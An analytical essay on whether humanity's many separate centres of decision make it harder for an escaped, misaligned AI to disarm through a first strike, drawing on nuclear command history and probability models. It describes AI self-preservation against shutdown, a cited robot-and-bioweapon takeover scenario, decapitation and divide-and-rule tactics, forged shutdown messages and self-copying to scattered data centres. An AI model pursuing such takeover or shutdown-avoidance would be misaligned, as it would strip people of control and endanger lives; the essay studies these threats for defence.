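# Humanity without a single command as a defender against an AI attack

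## The first-strike argument and the many centres of human decision

In nuclear strategy, a first strike is a surprise attack with overwhelming force on a nuclear-armed state. American and Soviet strategists developed the theory of such attacks during the Cold War, each with a single enemy government in mind. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since applied the theory to a conflict in which an AI system that has escaped its developers' control attacks humanity. It fits this conflict imperfectly because humanity, unlike the United States or the Soviet Union, has no single government or chain of command. Rival states, private firms and publics decide separately, and it is an open question whether this makes humanity easier or harder to defeat.

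### First strikes and second strikes

A state that attacks first wants to avoid retaliation, so it aims at the enemy's missile silos, submarine bases, bomber airfields and weapon stores. Strategists call this choice of targets counterforce. A disarming strike is a surprise counterforce attack meant to leave the victim unable to hit back. If some of the victim's forces survive and retaliate, that is a second strike. Both superpowers went to great lengths to make sure they could launch one. They hid missile submarines at sea, put missiles on trucks, kept bombers in the air and built warning systems that might give them time to launch before the enemy's warheads landed. That time kept shrinking. The bombers of the 1950s needed hours or days to deliver a first strike, the intercontinental missiles of the 1960s about thirty minutes, and missiles fired from submarines or nearby countries often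 less than ten.

In a decapitation strike, the attacker kills the leaders who could order a launch, or cuts the lines over which the order would travel. This takes less effort than hunting down every missile. The weapons survive, but nobody with authority tells the crews to use them. Whether that would work depends on what the leaders arranged beforehand, for instance whether they gave subordinates permission to fire if they lost contact with the capital.

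In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale lists the conditions for the threat of a second strike to deter: leaders must be able and willing to order it, forces must survive to carry it out, and the damage must be of a kind that the attacker minds. An attacker has to break only one of these conditions. Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all opponents together. According to pimpale, a technology confers such an advantage only if it breaks at least one of the conditions for deterrence.

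### The argument carried over to AI

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Almost any such goal is easier to reach with more computing power, money and freedom of action, and very hard to reach after a shutdown, so the system has a reason to prevent people from shutting it down. A system vastly stronger than everybody else could do this without hurrying, but the first-strike argument concerns one with a modest lead, which can do great damage but which people could still shut down if they noticed in time. Such a system may also be unsure how long its lead will last, and pimpale expects an actor bent on domination to take the first workable route, because competitors may catch up while it waits.

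In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) outline one possible first strike, in which an AI hacks humanoid robots, uses them to spread a mixture of bioweapons, and rebuilds the infrastructure under its own control once people can no longer respond. They present this as a simplified baseline and think other plans might be faster. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. A successful disarming strike by an AI would move an incident from the first category to the second.

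The philosopher Goldstein uses a model from political science in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* to examine why an AI would attack when it could bargain. Two sides, A and B, dispute a pot of resources of size 1. War destroys a share *d* of the pot, and the winner takes what is left. If A would win with probability *p*, A can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting and B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). With even odds and a fifth of the pot destroyed, each side can expect 0.4, so both do better than war under any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. The width of that range is always *d*, the share that war would destroy. Peace should therefore be the norm, and a war needs an explanation.

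Part of Goldstein's explanation is that the sides may misjudge *p*, since AI capabilities are hard to measure. But the first strike comes from the power shift, because both sides know that *p* will change. Suppose, for example, that there are two rounds, each with a pot of 1, and that war destroys a fifth of what is at stake. The winner of a first-round war keeps what remains of both pots, which is 1.6. Humanity would win that war with probability 0.8, so it can expect 1.28 from fighting. By the second round the AI has improved, and humanity's chance of winning is down to 0.1. Fighting then would be worth only 0.08 to humanity, so the AI would not need to offer more than that. Even if the AI gave up the whole first pot in return for peace, humanity would end with 1.08, so it does better by attacking now. A promise by the AI to be generous later would not help, because nobody could hold the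 AI to it.

States have reasoned like this about each other. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The rising power can reason the same way and attack before its rival does. Goldstein points out that an off-switch adds to the problem, because an AI that accepts one becomes weaker, so the compromise itself shifts the balance of power.

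Foreseeing an attack is a reason to strike first only if striking first improves the odds. Suppose an AI disarms people with probability *s* if it strikes, gets its way with probability *w* if it waits, and faces certain shutdown after a failed strike. Striking is then better only if *s* is greater than *w*. A system that can lie low and grow has a high *w* and should wait. One that expects people to discover it within days has a *w* near zero and would strike even at very poor odds. A defender who is hard to disarm therefore deters the first kind of system much better than the second. Goldstein's model does not give a value for *s*, which depends on whom the AI attacks.

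### One opponent or many

People usually state the argument in phrases such as "humans could switch it off" and "it must disarm humanity first". Both phrases describe humanity as a single actor. Goldstein's model does so formally, with two parties, A and B, one of which is humanity. He discusses AIs starting a civil war in a weak state and outside powers stepping in, so he knows that there are many states, but the bargaining in his model is always between two parties.

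He works at this level because AIs might go to war as one superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical copies or a union of different systems, and he wants conclusions that hold in every case. He argues that the structure of the game matters more than the structure of the players. He also leaves out the motives of particular leaders and interest groups because he thinks nobody can forecast them for a future war.

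The simplification seems defensible for his own question, which is whether war is likely, because a power shift gives the declining side a motive to fight whether it has one government or two hundred. It is a bigger problem when the question is whether a first strike would succeed. The number of human players, and how they are connected, can affect the model only through *p*, which the modeller has to set at the start. The simplification also matters for the bargain, since a deal between A and B requires somebody who can sign for B, and an AI that faced several governments could sign with one and attack the rest.

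The treatment is also lopsided towards coordination among AIs. Goldstein gives a whole section to whether AIs could fight without a government of their own, and one of his remedies is to build AIs so different from each other that they find it hard to coordinate. Whether separate AI systems would act together at all is disputed. He borrows an image from the strategist Thomas Schelling, in which a man with six bullets holds off a mob of twenty because the mob cannot coordinate. Goldstein uses the mob to represent AIs, but it could just as easily represent people.

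### Who decides on the human side

A centre of decision is a state, firm or other body that can decide on its own to resist and has some means of doing so. About 100 to 120 American nuclear bombs are at airbases in five or six allied countries, but the bases are not additional centres because the United States keeps custody of the bombs. A divided defender is a set of centres that face the same attacker and obey no common command.

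The most heavily armed centres are the nine states with nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the estimates below of their arsenals in January 2026. The stockpile is every warhead available for use, and deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

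| State | Stockpile | Of which deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 620 | 34 |
| France | 290 | 280 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 |
| India | 190 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | none |
| Israel | 90 | none |
| North Korea | 60 | none |
| Total | 9,745 | 4,012 |

Retired warheads awaiting dismantling bring the world total to 12,187. All these numbers are approximate. Those for Russia and the United States have become harder to check since the New START treaty, under which the two countries exchanged data, expired in February 2026.

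Probably fewer than nine nuclear-armed states would be ready to respond to a surprise attack. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles. Nearly all are Russian or American, and smaller numbers belong to France and Britain. China and India may now keep a few ready at times, though Kristensen and Korda stress how uncertain this is. The other three states keep their warheads in storage, and crews would have to prepare them before use. Britain normally has one missile submarine at sea, with about 40 warheads aboard.

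It is also unclear what a nuclear second strike would do to an AI. Deterrence depends on threatening damage that the attacker wants to avoid, and Goldstein observes that an AI may have no cities or civilians, while its data centres may stand inside human cities. Retaliation would have to destroy the machines the AI runs on or cut off their electricity. A nuclear burst at high altitude could wipe out electronics over a wide area, but it would do enormous harm to the people who live there.

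For states in general, sabotage looks more useful than nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe how a government could disable a rival's AI project in stages: spying on it, covertly corrupting its training, launching open cyberattacks on its cooling systems or power plants, and, as a last resort, hitting the data centre with missiles. They think that any single rival who judged a project too dangerous could stop it. More than 180 states have no nuclear weapons, but some of them could manage at least the early steps, and any of them could cut the power to a data centre on its own soil. However, the saboteur has to know where the project is. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that an escaped AI might copy itself to scattered data centres, and a list of targets would be much less useful against those copies.

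AI developers have fewer means but are much closer to the problem. A developer can shut down the system it runs, as long as no copy has left its control. It can also disclose what it has seen, which may well be its most important power, since no other centre can act against a threat it has not heard of.

The makers of AI chips and the operators of cloud computing control the computing power an AI needs to run. An operator can switch off a customer's machines today, and chip makers might one day do more. Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that need regular cryptographic permission to keep working and that shut down if someone moves them to an unauthorised country. These are proposals, but some current chips have security features that engineers could build on.

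Publics fit the definition least well, because millions of people seldom decide anything together. But an AI without a large workforce of robots depends on people to run power stations, move goods and replace broken hardware, and unions, utilities or whole towns could refuse to do that work. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, expect economies to become so dependent on AI that halting it would cut people off from their own livelihoods, and a refusal will not last if the strikers run out of food before the AI is stopped.

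### Two senses of "divided"

Humanity lacks a common command, and its members have conflicting interests. Either can occur without much of the other. Britain and France have separate commands but largely shared interests. In the Northwood Declaration of July 2025 they agreed that their nuclear forces "can be coordinated", and a joint steering group now meets for that purpose, but the forces remain independent. India and Pakistan have both separate commands and conflicting interests. In their brief conflict of May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

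Humanity has no common command that an attacker could destroy in a decapitation strike. An attacker who kills the government in Paris still has to deal with London, Delhi and Beijing. The drawback is that nobody can order a joint reply. Each centre has to decide for itself who attacked it, and a government that wrongly suspects its neighbour may well retaliate against it. *Infinite Potential*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Proper attribution of the attack emerged as a key need for shaping the international response.

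Conflicting interests expose humanity to divide and rule, which means preventing opponents from acting together by treating them differently, setting them against each other or dealing with each alone. An AI could use quarrels that already exist. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival state, and people who reason that way could also be open to an offer from the AI itself. Bodies that keep separate commands mostly do so because their interests differ, so it is hard to get the protection against decapitation without the exposure to divide and rule.

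How useful humanity's division into many centres is in defence depends on whether an attacker can disable all the centres at once, whether any that survive can win or only make the attacker's victory harder, and whether the attacker can avoid most of the fight by turning some centres against the others.

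## What happens when a command is destroyed

American officers and analysts have described in detail how a decapitation strike could keep the United States from launching its nuclear weapons, and what its governments did about it. Their accounts are also relevant to humanity's position, because several of the remedies gave more people the power to decide.

### From warning to launch

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces such an order from the first satellite signal to the turning of the launch keys. *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) gives a timetable for a Russian attack with intercontinental missiles. Blair served as a missile launch officer in Montana in the 1970s. The table follows his timetable, and its last column lists the losses that would break each step.

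| Minutes after Russian launch | Step | What happens | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | Warning | Satellites detect the heat of the missiles, two headquarters judge whether the attack is real, and officers alert the president | Blind satellites, false data |
| 9 to 17 | Decision | An officer briefs the president, who chooses a response | Death of the president, loss of contact |
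| 17 to 17.5 | Authentication | The president proves his or her identity with a code | Loss of the code card |
| 18 to 20 | Transmission | The Pentagon sends a coded order to the crews | Loss of command posts or radio links |
| 20 to 27 | Execution | Crews check the order, unlock the missiles and fire them | Loss of crews or missiles |

The first Russian warheads would land after 27 to 30 minutes, so the American missiles would leave their silos barely in time. The president would have about six minutes to decide. Blair thinks cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast might destroy Washington with no warning.

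Killing the president does not by itself end the chain of command, since the law names successors. But a successor must be alive, know that the office has passed on, and reach a command post that can confirm the succession. Such links can fail even in peacetime. When a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with his code card in a pocket, and the FBI later recovered the card from a bin.

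The order is a message of about 150 characters, and several places can send it. If the Pentagon is gone, Strategic Command in Omaha can take over, as can two types of command aircraft. One of these, the E-6B, can launch the land-based missiles itself. Knight-Boyle reports that the other, the E-4B, moves between randomly chosen bases and that one E-4B is always ready to take off within minutes. Blair is less confident, because a surprise attack could catch the aircraft on the ground. During the Cold War the air force kept a command aircraft in the air around the clock, but its three-mile antenna tended to jam as it unspooled. Analysts also predicted that the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions would ruin its steering within minutes. Engineers have since protected the electronics of such aircraft.

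The bottom of the chain of command is harder to disable than the top. Five two-officer crews watch over each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and any two crews can launch them, so an attacker would have to stop four of the five. Submarines at sea are harder to reach than any silo.

A decapitation strike might need few warheads. Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, estimated that 1 to 5 percent of either superpower's arsenal could disable the other's command system, and he thought 1 percent would probably be enough. Blair estimated that it would take a few dozen warheads on the right command posts and communication sites. Neither estimate comes from a test, and Steinbruner's percentages refer to the much larger arsenals of the 1980s. Blair judged that the submarines could last for months, but that the network that commands them would probably collapse within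 minutes or hours.

Repairs to the command system have lagged behind new threats. In his earlier *Strategic Command and Control*, Blair traced three decades of attempted repairs, including backup channels and new procedures, and found that better Soviet weapons kept exposing the system to new dangers. Intruders could now also corrupt the warning data a president would rely on, and many of the system's electronic parts come from foreign suppliers that the Pentagon cannot fully check. An AI attacking through software could therefore damage the warning and transmission steps without killing anybody.

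### Always and never

A broken chain of command leaves armed crews without orders, and what they do next depends on choices their government made in peacetime. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to fire when ordered and never to fire otherwise, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma. According to *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), each of the nine nuclear-armed states strikes a slightly different balance between the two aims.

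The same device often serves one aim and harms the other. A lock that opens only with a code from above stops a rogue crew from launching, but it also stops a loyal crew if nobody is left to send the code. Lewis and Tertrais name the United States, Russia, France and Pakistan as countries known to have such locks. They also distinguish the authority to order a launch, which usually belongs to a top leader, from the ability to carry it out, which belongs to people much lower in the chain of command. Most states divide that ability so that no officer can launch alone.

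Steinbruner writes that in peacetime a military's overriding aim is to prevent any unauthorised use of weapons. If it kept those rules unchanged in a severe crisis, an enemy could defeat it by destroying its central command, so forces also practise making sure that orders arrive and that crews obey. As a crisis deepens, they shift towards this second aim, and much of the shift happens without central direction because the procedures are too complex and widely dispersed. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Navy carried out extensive operations against submarines under its own rules, and the committee managing the crisis in Washington did not know about them in advance.

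The risk of a wrongful launch grows with the number of people who may order one. As a made-up example, suppose seven commanders can each order a launch, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of ordering one wrongly. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful launch over thirty years is 1 − 0.999^210, or about 19 percent, compared with about 3 percent for a single commander. The errors would be less independent if a false alarm fooled all seven at once, but the example shows why governments hesitate to share launch authority. Arceneaux, who studies nuclear command systems, argues that states endanger stability if they delegate the ability to use the weapons early in a crisis.

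### Orders given in advance

A government can try to avoid the dilemma by launching its missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive. The United States gained this ability in the early 1970s, when it deployed satellites that could detect a launch within a minute. But a government that does this has to trust the warning. In the two most frightening false alarms of the Cold War, the American warning crews needed eight minutes to rule out an attack, and their superiors immediately dismissed them for exceeding the three-minute limit.

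President Dwight Eisenhower had chosen another method, pre-delegation, giving subordinates advance authority to use weapons if their leaders were dead or out of reach. In the 1950s his forces had almost no early warning and no fast way to receive an order. In April 1956 he allowed air-defence units to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory, and in May 1957 he authorised broader rules. Burr (2001) published the resulting instructions in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*.

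The instructions covered a nuclear attack on the United States and a major assault on large American forces abroad. A commander could act only if he had no time or no way to reach the president. The assault abroad could be conventional, so if Soviet-led troops had overrun American forces in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the commander in Europe could have replied with nuclear weapons. His authority would have lasted only until he could reach the president or a lawful successor. Eisenhower spent years tightening the wording because he feared somebody might assume the authority through accident or misinformation. He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the text, and each had to certify that he had shown it to nobody else.

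Knight-Boyle describes a set of orders that went further. Code-named Furtherance and in force from 1957 to 1968, they called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, presumably even if China had played no part in it. In October 1968, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers unanimously urged him to revise the orders, and he did.

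Authority also spread downwards. According to Blair, every president from Eisenhower to Reagan kept some form of pre-delegation, and the senior commanders passed their authority on to other generals and admirals, usually of two-star rank. One of Blair's former superiors, who became deputy head of Strategic Air Command, told him after retiring that he could have ordered an all-out attack at his own discretion. President Kennedy left Eisenhower's instructions in place although his adviser McGeorge Bundy warned that a subordinate who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war.

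Blair says the practice ended in about 1993, under Bill Clinton, while Knight-Boyle dates the last formal grant of authority to 1992. Submarine crews could still physically fire without a code until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting locks to their missiles. The early history comes from declassified documents. For the later years Blair relies mostly on conversations with retired officers, so the details are less certain, although Clinton's defence secretary, William Perry, confirmed to him that the administration had ended the practice.

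The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* describes how it worked in four steps. Officials first had to switch it on in a crisis. Sensors then checked for the tremors, radiation and air pressure of a nuclear explosion. If they detected one, the system tried to contact the political and military leaders. If it got no answer, officers in an underground bunker received the authority to launch. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* quotes a fuller account from 2009. If the lines to the General Staff still worked and no further signs of attack appeared, the system would shut down after perhaps 15 minutes to an hour. If the lines had failed, authority would go straight to whoever was on duty, who might be a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer.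 Perimeter still left the final decision to a person, but unlike Eisenhower's commanders, these officers had no authority to launch in normal times.

Each new British prime minister writes letters telling the commanders of the country's four missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay in safes aboard the submarines, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that the options include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the choice to the captain and placing the submarine under an ally's command. A British crew needs no code from shore to fire its missiles. An attacker who killed the whole government could therefore still face retaliation, and would not know in advance whether the prime minister had ordered it.

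### How far a nuclear state has a single command

With these arrangements, the difference between a nuclear state and humanity is one of degree. For more than thirty years, dozens of American officers may have been able to order a nuclear strike if the president could not be reached. The president was not always in charge even when alive and well. Blair was on duty one night in 1973 when his crew received a message to prepare for launch. He later learned that a handful of officials had put American forces around the world on alert without Richard Nixon, who was asleep.

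Nuclear-armed states and humanity still differ greatly in how centralised their decisions are. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making* points out that practically every nuclear-armed state reserves the decision to use its nuclear weapons for one person. The United States has moved back towards that arrangement since the Cold War. Officers with delegated authority also shared a list of targets and an enemy. Humanity's centres of decision share neither, but they can act without anyone's permission, and NATO considers its own separate centres an advantage for this reason.

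The remedies also have a gap if the attacker is an AI, because their designers expected a nuclear attack by a known state. Perimeter's sensors would detect nothing if an engineered disease killed the leadership in Moscow. Eisenhower's instructions described attacks by "Sino-Soviet forces", and according to Blair, later American arrangements required confirmed nuclear strikes by an identified enemy. An AI that killed leaders or cut their communications without setting off a nuclear weapon would meet none of these conditions. Orders like Furtherance might then be worse than nothing, since they could direct retaliation at a country that had done no harm. The British letters apply whenever the government is gone, but a submarine captain would probably not know which machines to hit.

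The always/never dilemma is much milder for means of resistance other than nuclear weapons. A company that wants to be able to shut down its own AI system needs the same five steps, from somebody noticing the danger to somebody cutting the power, and an AI could break any of them, for instance by forging a message from the chief executive. The company could protect itself by giving several technicians standing permission to stop the machines. A mistaken shutdown might cost it a lot of money and annoy its customers, but a mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions. Firms and power companies can therefore delegate far more freely than Eisenhower could.

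### Nobody left to order a ceasefire

Destroying a command can also hurt the attacker. If the surviving forces fight on under existing orders, the attacker may want to stop the war and find nobody who can call them off. Ballistic missiles cannot be recalled after launch, but bombers can be if someone has a working radio and the authority to recall them. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* reproduces instructions telling the American commander in the Atlantic to warn his aircrews that they might have to turn back before reaching their targets.

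American war games hid the problem by assuming that both governments and their communications would survive. The simulated wars in which Blair took part would pause for armistice talks and then resume. In a real decapitation, an officer acting on pre-delegated authority would be supposed to give it up once a lawful successor made contact. If there was no successor, or none with a working link, he would have no rule for when to stop.

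In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), Paul Bracken argued that in a crisis the central leadership acts less as a trigger than as a safety catch that keeps many other triggers from firing. On that view, an attacker who destroys the leadership may cause the retaliation it wanted to prevent, so an attacker who wants a limited war has good reason to leave the enemy's leaders alive. A captive ruler can be even more useful, as the Spaniards found when they seized the rulers of the Aztecs and the Incas.

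An AI attacking humanity would have this problem from the start. No government could order the others to stop fighting, even if every leader were alive and willing to talk. An AI that wanted to halt the war after a partial success would have to satisfy each centre that could still do it serious harm. This lack of authority also endangers people, since nobody could call off a government that had retaliated against the wrong neighbour.

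### Groups that lost their leaders

No nuclear state has ever had its command destroyed, so the closest evidence comes from terrorist and insurgent groups that lost their leaders. The three most prominent studies reach different conclusions.

Jenna Jordan, in *When Heads Roll* (2009), collected 298 cases from 1945 to 2004 in which a terrorist group lost a leader. She counted an attack on the leadership as successful if the group then stayed inactive for two years. Groups that had lost leaders were no more likely to collapse than groups in general, and large, old, religious or separatist groups that had lost leaders seemed, if anything, to survive longer.

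Bryan Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) followed 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008 and found that losing a leader significantly raised a group's risk of ending. The effect shrank as groups aged and may have disappeared in old ones. Price argues that leaders of terrorist groups are hard to replace because the groups work in secret and depend heavily on personal loyalty.

In *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), Patrick Johnston compared successful and failed attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders, using 118 attempts from 90 campaigns. Whether a bomb hits its target is partly luck, so the failures give some idea of what would have happened had the leader survived. After a successful attempt, the campaign was more likely to end soon, the government to win, and insurgent attacks to decline.

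Much of the disagreement arises because Jordan, Price and Johnston compare different things. Governments tend to hunt the leaders of strong groups, which would last longer anyway. Jordan's comparison with groups whose leaders nobody attacked can therefore make decapitation look useless. She also counts each lost leader separately. A group that survives four losses and collapses after the fifth adds four failures and one success to her data, while Price would record one group that ended. Johnston's comparison of successful and failed attempts deals with the selection of targets better, but a failed attempt may be a sign of poor intelligence or a weak army, and such a government would be less likely to win anyway.

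The studies also leave open whether decentralised groups survive better. People often assume they do, because no one leader is essential to a loose network. In a later article, *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* (2014), Jordan instead attributed resilience to popular support and to bureaucracy, meaning clear rules, a division of labour and officials who can step into a vacant post. These explanations are compatible, since an organisation can survive the loss of its leader either by having a replacement ready or by having parts that can manage without one. A group's age and size, which feature prominently in this research, are poor measures of how far its local units can act without orders.

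Recent Israeli strikes on the Lebanese movement Hezbollah and on Iran fit both explanations. An air strike in Beirut killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, on 27 September 2024, and another killed his expected successor within days. Hezbollah kept firing rockets into Israel for two months. It named a new leader in late October and accepted a ceasefire a month later, so losing its leaders did not prevent it from ending the fighting.

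On 13 June 2025, Israel killed the chief of staff of Iran's armed forces, the head of the Revolutionary Guards and the commander of the Guards' missile force. Iran fired ballistic missiles at Israel that evening. For about two decades the Guards have followed a doctrine called mosaic defence, under which provincial commands are meant to fight on alone if they lose touch with Tehran. The missile attack hardly tested this doctrine, because it came from a central force and Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, was alive and quickly appointed new commanders.

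These groups are an imperfect stand-in for humanity. The surviving members of a terrorist group usually want what the dead leader wanted, and they may fight harder to avenge him. If an AI destroyed the government of India, Pakistan's government would have no such loyalty and might see an opportunity. In this respect, the studies probably make a divided defender look more resilient than it is.

In another respect, the studies probably make humanity look weaker than it is, because they measure whether an organisation survives the loss of its own head, and destroying Britain's government would leave Brazil's in place. The results therefore apply more to each country or company than to humanity as a whole. Even for a single country the comparison is loose. Most governments have written rules of succession and do not need to hide, so the weakness that Price found in young terrorist groups applies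 less to them.

Another difference is speed. In Jordan's data, a group counts as a survivor even if it took months to recover, which would be far too slow for a government that had only a few days to shut down an escaped AI.

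## The chance of disabling many separate centres at once

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the military alliance of the United States, Canada and most of Europe, has the closest thing to an official doctrine of divided defence. Three of its members have nuclear weapons, and each decides alone whether to use them. NATO holds that this makes the alliance harder to attack. Its reasoning is based on a calculation of probabilities that also applies to an AI trying to disable many centres of decision at once.

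### NATO's separate centres of decision

British officials first made the argument because they had trouble explaining what their own nuclear weapons were for. The American arsenal could already hit every target NATO had in mind, so a small British force seemed to add little. *The British Bomb and NATO* (Davis, 2015) quotes Denis Healey, defence secretary in the mid-1960s, replying that an alliance deters its enemies far better if it has more than one centre of decision. In 1980 a later defence secretary, Francis Pym, explained to Parliament that a Soviet attack in Europe might threaten Britain's survival more directly than America's, so Soviet leaders had to expect a greater chance that one of the two governments would use nuclear weapons.

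For example, suppose Moscow put the chance of an American nuclear response at 0.5 and the chance of a British one at 0.3. If the two governments decided independently, the chance that neither would respond would be 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so the British force would raise the chance of a response from 0.5 to 0.65.

NATO adopted this language slowly. Its Ottawa Declaration (NATO, 1974) recognised that two European members had nuclear forces "capable of playing a deterrent role of their own", but did not mention centres of decision. NATO's main strategy statements, called Strategic Concepts, credited the British force with helping to protect the allies in 1991, 1999 and 2010. *Second Centers of Nuclear Decisionmaking* (Hoell, 2026) dates NATO's first explicit use of the idea to its 2016 Warsaw summit. The current Strategic Concept, from 2022, repeats the idea, stating that the separate centres "contribute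 to deterrence by complicating the calculations of potential adversaries" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *NATO sends nuclear retaliation warning to Russia and China*).

Hoell gives two reasons why they might do so. The first, which was Pym's point, is that Britain or France could strike if the United States hesitated. The second is that an attacker who destroyed one ally's nuclear forces would still face retaliation from the others. Against an AI that attacks everybody, the survival of some centres probably matters more than differences in their willingness to strike.

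Britain and France have recently moved closer together without merging their centres. Before the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, France had never publicly said that it could coordinate its nuclear forces with another country, according to *The Northwood Declaration* (2025), a commentary by the London research institute IISS. Possible next steps range from joining each other's exercises to coordinating submarine patrols and writing complementary strike plans. The Center for Global Security Research (2025) notes that the declaration's wording does not make clear whether the two governments promised to coordinate or only acknowledged that they could.

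In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced a policy of "forward deterrence", under which French nuclear-armed aircraft could deploy temporarily to allied countries. AP's *Inside Macron's new deterrence strategy* (2026) reports that he had begun talks with eight governments and insisted that the French president alone would decide on any strike. Ten countries now take part to varying degrees, according to the Hindustan Times' *France's Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check*. One of Macron's advisers said the plan gave Russia another layer to interpret and France new ways to disperse its weapons in a crisis. Dispersal would make France harder to disarm, but the aircraft, like the American bombs at allied airbases, would not add a centre of command.

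Closer ties also make separate centres more like a single one. Governments that plan together can avoid sending Moscow contradictory signals. *The Archipelago and the Umbrella*, which Stokes (2026) wrote with the French diplomat Astrid Chevreuil, argues that France and NATO should guard against such signals. But Stokes, who used to direct nuclear policy on NATO's staff, wants France to keep its consultations bilateral, so that an adversary still has to guess how several independent powers would react.

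Sceptics doubt that the centres are separate in practice. Davis finds it inconceivable that Britain would fire its missiles against American opposition, and experts dispute whether it could aim them without American help. The IISS observes that Moscow tends to regard the British force as an appendage of the American one, so Russian planners may count two centres where NATO counts three. A government that praises the second centre also casts doubt on the American promise to defend Europe, because a second centre is useful mainly if the first might fail to act. In 2014 the Trident Commission, a cross-party British inquiry, left open how much the second centre would matter in future.

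An AI attack would remove some of these difficulties. If Washington and Warsaw were both under attack, nobody would need to ask whether Washington would risk its own cities for Warsaw. But the centres' independence would matter more, because an AI could exploit whatever they have in common.

### The basic calculation

Suppose an attacker strikes *n* centres and disables each with probability *p*. A centre is disabled if it does nothing effective, whether because it is destroyed, cut off or too confused to act. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of disabling every centre is *p*^*n*. With nine centres, an attacker that has a 90 percent chance of disabling each one has only a 39 percent chance of disabling all nine.

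The table gives the result for nine centres (the number of nuclear-armed states) and for fifty. The last two rows use different assumptions, explained below. Nobody has measured *p* for a real centre, so the figures only illustrate how the formula behaves and are not forecasts.

| Assumptions | 9 centres | 50 centres |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.005 |
| *p* = 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| *p* = 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
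| *p* = 0.90, attacker can tolerate one survivor | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| *p* = 0.90, plus a 0.3 chance that a shared weakness disables everyone | 0.57 | 0.30 |

Small differences in *p* have a large effect on the chance of disabling every centre. For a 90 percent chance of disabling all nine centres, an attacker can fail against each only about once in 86 attempts. With fifty centres, the limit is about once in 475. The acceptable risk of failure at each centre is roughly the total acceptable risk divided by the number of centres.

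Real centres differ in how hard they are to disable. The attacker's chance of disabling all of them is the product of the individual probabilities, so it can never exceed the chance of disabling the hardest one. If eight centres each fall with probability 0.99 and a ninth falls with probability 0.50, the attacker's chance of complete success is 0.46. Against nine equal centres with the same average *p*, it would be 0.55. A defender might therefore gain more from one very well-protected centre than from several additional weak ones.

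The formula also applies inside a centre. An attacker disarms a state with five missile submarines at sea only if it stops all five. If it stops each with probability 0.90, it stops them all with probability 0.59. To reach a *p* of 0.90 for that state, it would need to stop each submarine with probability of about 0.98. Assuming a success rate of 0.90 against a large nuclear power is therefore generous to the attacker, unless it can cut the submarines off from their commanders or mislead the people who give the orders.

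### Tolerating a survivor

The basic formula counts the strike as a failure if even one centre survives, but some attackers could tolerate one survivor. Their chance of success is the basic formula's result plus the chance that exactly one centre survives, which is *n*(1 − *p*)*p*^(*n* − 1). For nine centres and a *p* of 0.90, this doubles the chance of success from 0.39 to 0.77. If the attacker can tolerate two survivors, the chance rises to 0.95.

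The same tolerance hardly helps against fifty centres. With *p* at 0.90, an average of five would survive, and the chance that no more than one does is only about 3 percent. The attacker's chance of success depends on how many survivors it can tolerate compared with how many it should expect.

An attacker's tolerance for missed targets depends partly on how much damage it is willing to suffer. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* considers a state using AI to disarm its rivals, and one condition is whether the attacker would accept the loss of "a city or two". Missile defence could increase this tolerance, because the attacker would not have to destroy every missile on the ground. The United States currently has 44 interceptors for this purpose, and pimpale puts the accuracy of each at 55 percent. That is far too little defence against a large arsenal.

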